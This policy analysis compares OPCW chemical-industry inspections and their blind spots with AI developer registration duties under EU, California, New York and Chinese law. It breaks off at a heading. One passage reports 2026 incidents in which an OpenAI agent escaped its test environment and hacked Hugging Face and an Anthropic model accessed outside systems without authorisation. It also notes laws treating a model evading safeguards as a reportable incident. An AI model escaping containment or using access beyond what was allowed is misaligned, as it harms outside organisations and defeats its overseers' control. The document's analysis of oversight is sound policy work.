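Inspections take up little staff time at the average firm because they are rare. Suppose that five employees each spend three days on the preparation, the visit and the report, or 15 working days in all. If a site has a 3 per cent chance of an inspection each year, the average is less than half a working day a year. A firm that is inspected, however, spends the full 15 days. The OPCW reimburses governments for expenses such as the inspectors' transport, meals and interpreters, but the treaty does not provide for paying a firm for its employees' time.

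### Whether five days' notice is too long

During the negotiations, chemical companies worried about cost, disruption and trade secrets. Short, announced visits ease all three worries. With notice, a firm can have the right managers and records ready and decide in advance what to shield. Inspectors benefit too, because they have about a day at an unfamiliar plant and depend on its staff to explain the process, find the documents and take the samples. A resentful firm could waste much of that day without breaking any rule. When the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection, its then Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, spoke of the "key importance" of the industry's cooperation, Diplomat Magazine reported.

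One objection to five days' notice is that a plant could use the time to stop an illegal process, move its stock and wash the equipment. The warning also goes first to the government, which is the most likely organiser of a weapons programme. The treaty's rules give some weight to surprise, since they allow only 48 hours' notice at Schedule 2 sites and 12 hours before a team lands for a challenge inspection. Even so, governments discussed lengthening the notice period during their 2024 consultations on industry inspections, according to the OPCW.

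Defenders of the system can reply that large-scale production leaves traces that are hard to remove in five days. A plant that has made many tonnes of a chemical has bought raw materials, produced waste, worn out parts and occupied its reactors for weeks. Each leaves records, some of them held by suppliers, waste contractors or other agencies. To hide the production, somebody would have to alter many documents so that they still agreed with one another and with the equipment.

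This reply works well where the production was large and the government is willing to let inspectors see the records. It is weaker if the government is involved, because the government can refuse access to records and may have had months to prepare false ones. It is also weaker for small quantities, because a few hundred kilograms of a nerve agent would be militarily significant but would barely show in the accounts of a plant that makes thousands of tonnes of pesticide.

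Residues could expose some of these cases, since breakdown products can remain after the chemical itself has gone. But inspectors can find them only by taking samples, which they do on no more than 4 per cent of visits in these tiers. More frequent sampling would probably strengthen OCPF inspections more than shorter notice would. Notice of even 48 hours would still give a plant time to move its stock, while leaving honest firms less time to prepare.

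## What inspections have found and what they cannot detect

Inspectors made 396 visits to declared industrial sites in 2023 and 2024. They recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious category of discrepancy. Nor did the OPCW report weapons production at any of these sites. Smaller faults were common, as the OPCW's annual report for 2023 and the OPCW's for 2024 show. The figures cover all four tiers of industry unless marked:

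| Result | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 196 | 200 |
| Uncertainties | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections with issues requiring further attention | 10 (5%) | 11 (6%) |
| Inspections after which the OPCW recommended fuller information in declarations | 116 (59%) | 108 (54%) |
| OCPFs that were not inspectable because of declaration errors | 2 of 128 | 3 of 137 |

In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat had completed its 200 inspections for 2025, but did not give their results.

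### How accurate the declarations are

More than half of the visits led to a recommendation for fuller information, and about one in 19 raised an issue requiring further attention, which can mean an undeclared plant at a declared site. Governments therefore seem to declare the basic facts correctly but get many of the details wrong. OCPF declarations are not demanding, though, because they have only a few items and give output in broad ranges.

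Five of the 265 OCPFs that inspectors visited should not have been open to inspection. If the error rate is similar elsewhere, about 80 of the 4,441 OCPFs that appear to be inspectable are not. Inspectors can discover this kind of mistake because they visit sites on the list, but those visits cannot reveal a site that a government left off.

Even for the declared sites, two clean years rule out less than one might expect. Suppose that the 265 OCPF visits were a simple random sample, that a share *p* of all OCPFs were breaking the rules, and that a visit to such a site had a probability *d* of exposing it. The chance that every visit would come up clean is:

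(1 − *pd*)^265

If inspectors never missed a violation (*d* = 1), this chance would fall to 5 per cent when *p* was 1.1 per cent. The upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, would then be about 50 of the 4,441 sites breaking the rules. If inspectors caught only one violation in four (*d* = 0.25), the limit would rise to about 200 sites. Nothing suggests that any plant is making weapons, and more years without a detected violation would lower the limit. But the limit depends heavily on *d*, which nobody knows.

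### Plants missing from the lists

OPCW staff think that many sites go undeclared. *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) reports that Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told a new working group on AI in April 2025 that almost a third of member states had not yet put their obligations into national law. She said this had led to significant underreporting, particularly by countries with sizeable chemical industries. Her figure is close to the 63 countries that, by July 2025, had either reported no law or had a law that left out some of the OPCW's "initial measures". Of these, 27 had reported no law at all.

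Browne also described disagreements over what governments have to declare, including whether this covers chemicals made by biological processes. A plant can therefore be missing from the declarations because its government failed to look for it, or because the government concluded in good faith that the rules did not apply. The Secretariat has begun to explore using public data to support the declaration process.

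### Amounts below the thresholds

The thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes keep small producers off the lists, and a chemical attack may need far less. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2024 it found "reasonable grounds", its standard of proof, to conclude that the armed group Islamic State had shelled the Syrian town of Marea with sulfur mustard on 1 September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 people, and at least 11 of those exposed had symptoms consistent with sulfur mustard.

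The lists covered sulfur mustard, which is on Schedule 1. But an armed group files no declarations, and a few artillery shells hold far less than 30 tonnes.

Lawful industry raises the same difficulty. Some modern drugs work in such small doses that a factory could supply many patients without approaching any threshold, even though it needs staff and equipment that can handle very potent compounds safely. Browne cited these drugs' ingredients as another example of chemicals for which governments interpret the declaration rules differently, and member states discussed the ingredients in their 2024 consultations on industry verification.

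Lower thresholds would bring some of these factories onto the lists. But if the number of OCPFs doubled and the number of inspections stayed the same, each site's average chance of a visit would fall from about 3 per cent a year to 1.5. Many of the additions would be small firms with no experience of the rules, so the error rate would probably rise. Lower thresholds also would not help inspectors find a workshop whose owner did not intend to declare it.

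### Chlorine and tear gas

Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, and it is not a discrete organic chemical because it contains no carbon. A factory that makes only chlorine therefore does not have to declare its site, however much it produces. Water companies use chlorine as a disinfectant, and manufacturers use it to make plastics.

The Syrian air force used chlorine as a weapon. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigation team concluded that at least one helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The attack killed 43 people whom the team could name. In January 2026 the team reported that in October 2016 a helicopter controlled by the same military unit as in the Douma attack had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people.

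The general purpose criterion covers these attacks because chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when its holder intends to poison people with it. The Executive Council applied the criterion in July 2020, when it gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, including any chlorine not intended for permitted purposes. Syria completed none of the measures the Council had requested.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would probably achieve little. Governments would declare chlorine plants in the same broad ranges as other Schedule 3 producers, and the highest range starts at 100,000 tonnes a year. A plant could lose two cylinders without changing its declaration, and an inspector who checked its accounts would be unlikely to notice the loss.

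Factory inspections also cannot detect the use of tear gas in battle, which violates the treaty even though the product is lawful to own. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare, and 137 member states have declared that they hold riot control agents. In 2024, two laboratories designated by the OPCW found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench in Ukraine. By March 2026, the OPCW had made three visits at Ukraine's request and had confirmed CS in several battlefield samples.

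### Poisons that were not on a list

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived, but a woman in nearby Amesbury later died after handling a discarded container of the agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Using the agent was illegal under Article II, but no Novichok agent was on any schedule at the time.

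This gap mattered for inspections because a government may limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. A plant that made the Salisbury agent in 2017 could have passed such a test.

The treaty's negotiators expected new poisons to appear. As Walker explained in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, they included a simplified procedure for amending the schedules. Governments used it in November 2019 to add the Novichok group, and the change took effect 27 months after the attack.

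A more recent case suggests that listing one group of chemicals does not close the gap for long. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, was poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have synthesised it since the 1990s. The OPCW's Director-General described it as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Researchers once hoped to turn it into a painkiller but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a deadly one. It therefore has almost no commercial use, and no plant would have a commercial reason to make it by the tonne.

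The Director-General replied to the five governments that any chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The ban therefore covered epibatidine from the start. But inspectors look mainly for scheduled chemicals, and epibatidine is not one of them.

AI may further weaken controls based on fixed lists of chemicals. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of the working group that Browne addressed, covers subjects including automated laboratories and the prediction of molecular properties. In March 2026 it still awaited formal adoption by the OPCW's scientific advisers. Browne had told the group that advances in synthesis could make chemical agents easier to produce, in amounts below the thresholds, and that this raised doubts about a system based on schedules. At the same meeting, an IBM researcher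 described models that propose new molecules with chosen properties. A list of known chemicals cannot include such molecules in advance. The Secretariat has begun to explore a risk-based approach, but governments do not agree on how to define risk.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria's case involved a different part of the treaty, which requires countries to declare their chemical weapons and weapons factories when they join. Syria joined in 2013, under international pressure after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. By January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria had declared, including more than 1,300 tons of chemicals. They later verified the destruction of the last of its 27 declared production facilities.

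Syria's declaration was incomplete, however. From 2014 a special team compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and sent the government questions about the gaps. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on six more chemical agents and a substantial number of munitions. Of the 26 issues the team had raised, 19 were still open. Consultations had stopped for two and a half years from April 2021, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert.

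Inspectors had much stronger rights in Syria than they have at a commercial plant. At two sites of its military research centre, they could enter every room of every building and take samples twice a year. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of these sites. They returned for eight more rounds of inspections, but only the government could resolve the contradiction that sampling had exposed, and in November 2024 it still had not explained the chemical.

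Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successors let inspectors see much more. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, lists more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of them. Samples from buried barrels at one location contained two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, at several undeclared locations, inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News story.

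Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked Syria's new authorities to keep them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said a local scrapyard had destroyed them a month earlier. The government opened an investigation.

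Syria shows how far a state can mislead inspectors when it controls the sites, the records and the visas, but it is weaker evidence about the inspection of commercial industry. Syria had built its weapons programme before it joined the treaty, so the industry rules could not have deterred it, and the Secretariat's yearly draw of sites to inspect does not include military bases.

### Challenge inspections

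The negotiators knew that some relevant sites would stay off the lists. Walker wrote that they agreed on challenge inspections because covering every site a secret programme might use was not practically or politically achievable.

Any member state can demand an inspection at any location in another member state, declared or not. The request must name the place and the concern. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and doing so requires 31 votes, three-quarters of its 41 members. Otherwise the accused country has no right to refuse. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

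The accused country can still delay the inspection. It may negotiate over the site's perimeter, use managed access to protect secrets, and take up to 108 hours after the team lands to let inspectors inside. With the 12 hours' notice, this makes 120 hours, the same as the minimum notice for a routine visit to an OCPF. Unlike in a routine visit, inspectors can watch the vehicles leaving the site for most of that time.

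The OPCW reported that, as of October 2025, no government had ever requested a challenge inspection, though OPCW inspectors train and hold exercises for them. The OPCW does not explain why none has been requested.

- A request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can present their report as proof of its innocence, even if it spent the 120 hours clearing the site.
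- The request has to include evidence, which may reveal an informant or a surveillance method.
- The accused country can respond with a request of its own, perhaps for a sensitive military base.
- The accuser needs an address. After Salisbury, Britain knew where the attackers had used the nerve agent, but a challenge inspection would have required it to name a site to inspect.

Governments also have less drastic options. One country can ask another for an explanation while the Executive Council observes. Members have handled allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war this way. A country that has suffered an attack can invite OPCW experts to its territory, as Ukraine did. Governments created special teams for Syria.

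A challenge inspection probably would not have achieved more in Syria. The UN Security Council had already required the government in 2013 to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site they thought important, yet Syria denied the investigation team access to the country throughout 2023 and 2024. A right to enter is of limited use against a government willing to ignore it, although other countries can learn something from an open refusal.

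The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter violations even though no country has used it, because a government considering a secret plant has to allow for the possibility that a neighbour will find out and name it. But the threat probably weakens each time a serious allegation passes without a request, since the first country to request an inspection will seem to be doing something extraordinary.

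### In defence of the industry tiers

Defenders of the industry tiers can reply that most of these cases lie outside the tiers' purpose, which is to stop countries from rebuilding their arsenals. The declared arsenals held more than 72,000 tons of chemical weapons. Production on anything like that scale takes reactors, raw materials and trained staff, all of which the commercial chemical industry has.

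A government that used a declared plant for this purpose would have to falsify its records, keep its workers quiet and accept some risk of a visit. It could avoid that risk by building a separate plant, but this would cost more, and the plant would have no ordinary business to explain its purchases and waste. Either way, the tiers make a large programme more expensive and give other governments more opportunities to notice it. They were never likely to stop an assassin from using a few grams of nerve agent or an air force from dropping a cylinder of chlorine.

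The record is consistent with this defence but does not prove it. A programme that the tiers deterred would leave no trace. The hidden weapons described above came to light because people fell ill, experts talked or a government collapsed, so a programme that led to none of these might still be unknown. The discoveries do provide modest evidence in the tiers' favour. They did not depend on routine inspections, so they could have exposed a declared commercial plant that inspectors had missed, but the OPCW's accounts do not trace any of the weapons to such a plant.

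Another criticism is that the OPCW devotes too much of its inspectors' time to industry. In 2024 it used 2,223 inspector-days on industry and only 820 on non-routine missions, although the weapons it learned about in these years were in war zones and at military sites. Moving inspectors to those places would help where a government has invited them in, as Syria's now has. They have over 100 locations to check in Syria. The move would not help them find a secret programme elsewhere, because the Secretariat can go to an undeclared site only if a government asks it to. The Director-General reminded member states in March 2026, when he discussed Sudan, that the Secretariat has no authority to act on its own initiative in such cases.

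## Registration duties that AI developers already face

No government has applied the Convention's system of declaration and inspection to AI, but several have laws that require something like a declaration. The European Union keeps a list of models, New York will list developers from January 2027, and China lists services offered to the public. California keeps no register, but requires developers to publish documents and report accidents.

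### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain where each tier begins. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, however much compute was used to train it.

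A company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name is its *provider*. It must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request. The duty to notify the Commission begins only at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold, where the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". The chemical treaty requires a list of plants even in its least regulated tier, but the EU has no list of providers in its lower tier, so the AI Office has to identify them itself.

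A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and, if it exceeds the threshold, to notify before training ends. The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The estimate can be off by up to 30 per cent, so a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be above the threshold without knowing it, though it must keep checking its use as training continues.

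The provider may argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat cannot add a chemical plant to a government's declaration. Article 52 of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to notice an omission.

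These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

### Fine-tuners and the one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another firm's model becomes a provider. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is a proportion because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

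If a fine-tuner can't be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the fine-tuner knows this figure | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
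|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the second row, a fine-tuner who doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a threshold 60 times lower than one who does. A developer that publishes a model's weights but not its training compute can therefore make the rules stricter for everyone who builds on the model.

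In practice the rule exempts nearly all fine-tuners. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold and called it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the exemption as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the full set of duties applies, including notification.

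The rule also leaves some odd gaps. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another firm adds 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model has used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require notification if one firm had done all the work. But the first firm's model was below the threshold, and the second firm is not a provider because it added less than a third of the original model's compute, so neither has to notify. Similarly, if three firms in a row each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they receive, the last model has used more than twice as much compute as the original, but none of the three is a provider. The Commission's criterion is only indicative, so it could depart from it in such a case, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

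### Open weights in the European Union

Providers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk tier have lighter duties. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write guidance for firms that build on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and the provider does not charge for it. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires firms with very many users to obtain separate permission.

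The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and their providers must notify the Commission whether or not they publish the weights. If a developer uploads the weights to a public website, the developer, not the website, is the provider. The Commission therefore learns about a large open-weight model from one notification, but does not learn who downloads it.

### What the Commission may inspect

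The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tested. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

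Formally, these powers go much further than those of a chemical inspector at an OCPF, who needs the government's agreement to see records. But the Commission has no yearly programme of visits, and its capacity is limited. Before enforcement began, the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The AI Office can also use information from outside the notifications. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), whistleblowers at AI companies now have a secure channel for reporting, and firms that build on a provider's model have another for reporting suspected violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention was meant to have a similar source of information in proposals by States Parties, but governments have never agreed how to use them.

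### The dispute over research and testing

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. An agent from the AI company OpenAI escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A model from Anthropic, another AI company, gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

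Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to an account by the broadcaster Euronews cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

However, Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as it stood after that summer's revision. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report with opposing views on whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting an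 agent into service. A Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording. The Act defines both placing on the market and putting into service as forms of supply, and nobody supplies an agent that breaks out. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but a company can reply that it meant to keep the test closed.

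The Commission may have a better argument, because its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run and require providers to assess systemic risks throughout that life. If a company later sells the model in the EU, poor containment during testing could count as a failure to assess its risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources describe such a theory. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

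A developer that trains a very large model and never releases it in the EU is not clearly a provider, so it may have nothing to notify. The guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product sold to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for research would still not count as on the market.

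### From a proposed federal registry to state laws

In the United States, the idea of a register predates all the laws now in force. In July 2023, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed in an essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, that developers of large models disclose basic facts about them to the government in confidence. The government would then know which models existed before it decided how to regulate them.

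Congress did not create such a registry, but President Biden took a step towards one in October 2023, when he signed an executive order that required reports on the largest models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed a rule to carry out the order. Every quarter, companies would have had to report any plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a computing cluster above a set capacity, within the next six months. The bureau would then have asked about security, possession of the model weights and safety test results.

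This proposal was in some ways closer to the chemical system than any law now in force. It covered the equipment as well as the product, and it applied at the planning stage, whether or not the company meant to release the model. But the bureau never finalized the rule, which depended on the executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed an order directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

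AI developers' standing duties to report now come from the states, but the federal government can still investigate particular companies under its general powers. In October 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's notification threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

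The law firm Mayer Brown summarizes the main requirements of California's SB 53 in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Frontier developers must publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to others. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office, such as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The deadline for these incident reports is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

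None of these duties requires a developer to register with the state. The state can compile a list of large developers from what they publish, but the list would omit any company that publishes nothing because it thinks the law does not apply to it. SB 53 gives officials no right to enter a company or test its models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, so they have some of the confidentiality that protects chemical declarations.

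#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both states require the same frameworks and public reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

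New York imposes a true registration duty. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement must give the company's identity and contact details, and its ownership if it is privately or closely held. Developers also pay a share of the department's costs, whereas chemical firms pay the OPCW nothing. They must report incidents within 72 hours.

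The department can make detailed rules as well as enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may later require more information on the form. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and other violations can bring penalties of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A large AI company that ignored the filing duty for a year would owe $365,000. Like the modest American penalty for failing to declare a chemical plant, that fine alone is unlikely to make a large firm comply, though publicity might.

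### China's filing system

China has by far the longest list, but for a different purpose. Its duties apply, regardless of the amount of compute, to online services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning services that could influence what many people think or do.

China's filing system began with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or rank search results. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces the system to rules that took effect in March 2022. Providers of influential services must file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and carry out a security assessment. The filing includes the provider's name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. In January 2023, further rules extended the duty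 to synthetic text, sound and images, and to companies that supply the technology behind another firm's service.

The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. A company that offers the public an influential service must complete a security assessment and a filing. If its application merely calls a model that another company has already filed, it completes a simpler registration with the local regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the official totals at the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and a later entry from Digital Policy Alert give the additions for early 2026:

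| Period | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total | 868 | 530 |

These are counts of services and applications, not companies, and one company can have several. Registrations grew faster than filings in 2025, as one would expect when more firms build on existing models.

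Under the Interim Measures, regulators can inspect a service and require its provider to explain how its algorithm works and the sources, scale and labelling of its training data. Fines under the 2022 rules are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the authorities can also suspend a service, which would usually cost a company far more.

The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so publishing weights for download does not seem to require a filing by itself. Someone who fine-tunes those weights and runs a public chatbot on the result has to deal with the regulator, and probably needs a full filing, because the altered model is no longer the one that somebody else filed.

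### Developers, models and services

| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the duty | Model | Developer and its models | Developer | Public service |
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds as California | Influence on public opinion |
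| What the regulator receives | Compute estimate and method; further information on request | Risk summaries and incident reports | Identity, ownership and incident reports | Details of the service and algorithm; security assessment |
| Regulator | European Commission (AI Office) | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration and its local offices |
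| Inspection | Yes, including weights and source code | No | No testing regime like the EU's | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 100,000 yuan under the 2022 rules; suspension |
| Number on the list | The Act requires a public list of models | No register | First filings due in 2027 | 868 services and 530 applications by April 2026 |
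| Open weights | Exempt from some duties, but not from notification | No exemption | No exemption | No filing for publication alone |
| Fine-tuners | Covered above a third of the original compute | Covered only if they use frontier-scale compute themselves | As in California | Covered if they offer an influential public service |

A list of developers is the easiest to maintain, because there are few large AI companies and they seldom change their names. Officials can use it to find whom to call after an accident, but not to learn what each company is training. Even the sparse declaration for an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) includes the product group and a range for the output.

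A regulator learns more from a list of models, and this approach is closer to how the Convention treats Schedule 3 chemicals, which governments declare by name. But chemists agree on whether two samples are the same compound, whereas a model can change a little every week, which is why the EU needs its one-third rule.

China's list of services covers more of the companies that build on other developers' models than the EU and California rules do. Suppose a large American company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a start-up fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP and sells it as a chatbot in Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai. The large company has to notify the Commission and publish its reports in California. The start-up is far below the EU and California thresholds for fine-tuners, so it would have to file only in China.

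If the start-up instead kept the altered model for its own use, it would not have to register the model in any of these places. The same would normally be true of someone who fine-tuned a model to remove its safeguards and plan an attack, since they would have no reason to offer the result to the public.

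## Registration thresholds for model developers and fine-tuners

An official who wanted to register AI developers could copy much of the chemical declaration form, but deciding who has to fill it in would be harder.

The comparison below uses the developer as the unit. Declaring a chemical plant site identifies both a place and its operator, but in AI the two are often separate, because a developer may rent chips in several data centres that belong to other companies. A list of data centres would be fairly short. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. But the list would name the data centres' owners instead of the developers, and it could miss a training run spread across many small clusters.

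| Chemical rule | AI counterpart | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant site under one operator | Developer, including its affiliates | Mostly, but a developer's machines may be at several addresses |
| Tonnes made in a year | Operations used to train a model | Partly. Firms can count both, but a tonne is used once and a model can be copied |
| Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection | Separate thresholds for registration and audit | Yes |
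| Broad output ranges | Compute ranges, each ten times the one before | Yes. Rivals would learn little about a developer's budget |
| Product group codes | Codes for fields of use | For specialised models, yes. A general model would need nearly every code |
| Lower threshold for PSF chemicals | Lower threshold for biology and cyber operations | Partly. A chemist can test for phosphorus, but a model's field is a matter of judgement |
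| Chemicals that a plant makes and uses up itself still count | Models that a company uses only internally still count | Yes |
| Blending is not production | Running or compressing a model is not training | Mostly. Merging two models can produce a new one with little or no training |
| Advance notice of Schedule 3 production | Advance notice of large training runs | Yes. Developers reserve the chips beforehand |
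| Two governments report each sale abroad | Downloads | No. Nobody reports the receiving end |
| Exclusion for hydrocarbons | Exclusion for some harmless kinds of model | Partly. A harmless model is harder to define than a hydrocarbon |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant's production includes chemicals that it makes and uses up itself. Applying the same rule to AI developers would close a gap in EU law, which may not cover a model kept for research.

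The case for a lower threshold in sensitive fields is strong for biology. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, searched in 2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it found none in biology. A register with a single threshold at that level would have missed the whole field. President Biden's revoked executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Cyber operations are harder to separate, because almost every general model learns from computer code, and the ability to find flaws in programs is useful for both repairing and attacking them.

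### A three-tier registry

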